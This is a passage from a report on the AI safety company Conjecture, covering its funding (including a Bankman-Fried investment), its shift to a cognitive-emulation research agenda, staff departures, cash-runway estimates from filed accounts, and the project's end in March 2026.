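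Bankman-Fried had already invested in Conjecture. When an investor goes bankrupt, the company normally keeps the money, and his creditors can take over his shares. Fortune (2022) reported the day before the bankruptcy filing that FTX's stakes in startups might pass to creditors or receivers. An investor at the firm Framework told the magazine that such a stake becomes "dead weight on the cap table", the record of who owns a company.

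For its December 2022 article *FTX's venture investments in limbo with SBF in custody*, Fortune contacted more than two dozen companies that had taken money from FTX Ventures or Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Colin Armstrong, founder of the startup Paragraph, said he had no indication that he would have to return the investment. LayerZero said it had bought back FTX's stake before the bankruptcy.

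US bankruptcy law allows the administrators of a failed company to reclaim some earlier payments. A startup that sold its shares in good faith at a fair price has a defence, while a charity that gave nothing for a donation is more likely to have to return it. Conjecture therefore probably kept Bankman-Fried's money, though having a bankrupt shareholder could have complicated later fundraising.

It is also unclear who legally owned the stake. Conjecture's launch post named Bankman-Fried himself, not FTX or Alameda. In December 2022 the Financial Times published a list of the two firms' investments. The Block's *Analysis of Alameda's and FTX's Venture Portfolio* (2022) counted 473 of them, worth about $5.3 billion, and warned that the list might be incomplete. *Inside Alameda's European startup portfolio* (O'Brien, 2023) found that 16 of the companies were European, but it is not established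 whether Conjecture was one of them. The stake belonged to the bankrupt group if Conjecture was among those companies, and was part of Bankman-Fried's personal assets if he had invested in his own name.

### Grants for other people's programmes

Conjecture received some charitable money that was not for its own research. By November 2022 it was the fiscal sponsor of two training programmes in London, so it received and administered their money. MATS pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, and ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for that research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $245,000 for MATS in April 2023. Counting that grant as an investment in Conjecture would overstate how much EA funders were willing to put into the company.

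The founders called the sponsorship "a bright spot" in their first eight months, but did not count it as direct progress on alignment. The critics worried that the sponsorship made Conjecture look more respectable than it deserved, because newcomers would come across the company through these programmes without knowing its history.

### From several research directions to one

The shortage of money also narrowed the research. In the 2022 retrospective, the founders wrote that they still thought many different bets gave the best chance of solving alignment, but that with limited funding they had decided to concentrate on a single agenda.

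The founders were also disappointed with what they had tried. The interpretability team had proposed that the basic units of a neural network might be geometric regions called polytopes instead of individual neurons, but the founders thought this idea had so far had negligible practical value. Conjecture's work on models as simulators had been popular, but more experienced researchers had not found it helpful. Refine, the incubator run by Adam Shimi, had introduced its five participants to the field but had not produced the radically different research agendas it was meant to, and Conjecture had no plans to run it again.

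The founders thought they had spent too long polishing their work, partly because they had overestimated how much polish would help with funders. They decided to publish rougher results sooner and work in shorter cycles.

The single agenda became cognitive emulation. Developers of large language models usually train a system until it gives good answers, even if nobody fully understands how it reaches them. Conjecture wanted systems that reason in steps people can understand and whose limits people can predict before using them. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, describes the approach as an intermediate step towards alignment, not a complete solution. Such systems would be useful even if nobody had yet aligned an unrestricted AGI.

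Leahy and Alfour presented the idea in a post called *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. LessWrong's index of posts about the company, *Conjecture (org)*, also lists two readers' questions about the proposal. In June 2023, the critics said they expected the approach to take huge amounts of effort and talent. They also said that Conjecture had not answered requests for a concrete research path, and that its secrecy policy kept outsiders from judging whether the approach was workable. The secrecy may have been justified on safety grounds, but it made it harder for Conjecture to persuade people to pay for the work.

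Two researchers who wrote together as janus, and had published the simulator theory, left Conjecture in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers also left after the change of direction, including Lee Sharkey, who had worked on polytopes. The founders' new agenda in November 2022 still included interpretability, but seven months later much of that team was gone. The critics did not report why these people left, though the timing suggests that the new direction contributed.

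Meanwhile the company had set up a product team under a separate brand, Lemma Labs, which planned to build many demonstrations quickly and see which ones outside testers liked. Ben Pace, whose Bay Area offices the Conjecture team had visited, commented on the Alignment Forum's copy of the retrospective that selling products might be "the beginning of the end". He thought Conjecture might need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and that this would destroy its focus on alignment. In the same comment he said its team was far more competent than he had expected. He also said he didn't know what he would do in Conjecture's place if rich donors refused to fund it.

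### How long the money lasted

If Conjecture had only $10 million and employed 22 people at $200,000 to $300,000 each, staff would have cost $4.4 million to $6.6 million a year. The money would have lasted about 18 to 27 months, not counting any spending on computing. Starting from April 2022, the company would have run out between October 2023 and July 2024, or somewhat later because it began with a smaller team.

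Conjecture Ltd's filed accounts, as reported by Endole, show £2.86 million in the bank at the end of 2024, £4.8 million less than a year earlier. The company must therefore have had about £7.7 million, or nearly $10 million, at the end of 2023. By then it had been paying staff and computing bills for 21 months, so it had almost certainly taken in well over $10 million. This supports the earlier conclusion from the company's debts and means that the simple runway estimate was too pessimistic.

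During 2024 the company's cash fell by an average of £400,000 a month. With 21 employees, that is about £229,000 (roughly $290,000) per employee for the year, which is near the top of the range in the illustration. This figure covers all spending, including computing and rent, minus whatever the company earned. Endole has no turnover figure, so it is unclear how much the products brought in.

At the 2024 rate, the remaining £2.86 million would have lasted about seven months, until early August 2025, but the project continued until March 2026. To last that long on its cash alone, Conjecture would have had to cut its monthly spending by more than half. It may have done this partly by reducing its staff, since an undated Rocketlist page lists 18 employees. It also had about £1.5 million in other assets at the end of 2024 and may have been able to turn some of them into cash. The rest could have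 come from customers or new investors, but there is no well-supported report of a later funding round.

### The last product plan and Leahy's departure

Conjecture's final strategy was to turn cognitive emulation into a commercial product. Its roadmap for 2025 and beyond set out a plan for "Cognitive Software". The introduction on LessWrong mentions "Carcinogenic Complexity" and "Software Senescence", so the company was apparently concerned that programs become harder to understand and maintain as they grow. A product that helped with this could have earned money from businesses while applying Conjecture's ideas about understandable systems.

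The accounts show that Conjecture began 2025 with about seven months of cash, which supports Buteau's point that a lack of funding helped push the company towards a product that year.

The founders had also become more interested in politics. They had at first doubted that efforts to coordinate AI developers could achieve much, but wrote in their 2022 retrospective that they had changed their minds. Leahy later spoke to policymakers and attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Leahy, Alfour, Scammell, Shimi and Andrea Miotti later published *The Compendium*, a collection of arguments about the race to build AGI and how to avoid a catastrophe.

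In March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, on his personal website, that the project was ending. He was becoming US director of ControlAI, a non-profit he had previously advised, which works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. The move was consistent with the call Conjecture's leaders had made in 2023 for a ban on superintelligence.

The end of the project did not automatically close the company, since a company can remain on the UK register long after it stops working. Endole still listed Conjecture Ltd as active in about January 2026, with its accounts for 2025 due by the end of September. This report does not establish the company's legal status after January.

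It is also unclear what Conjecture told its investors or whether it repaid any of them. They probably didn't receive much in 2024, since the company's cash fell that year by about what a company of 21 people would spend on operating costs. At the end of 2024, its assets exceeded its debts by £3.96 million, less than it would lose in another year at the same rate. Unless it received new money or sold its technology, little would have been left for shareholders by March 2026.
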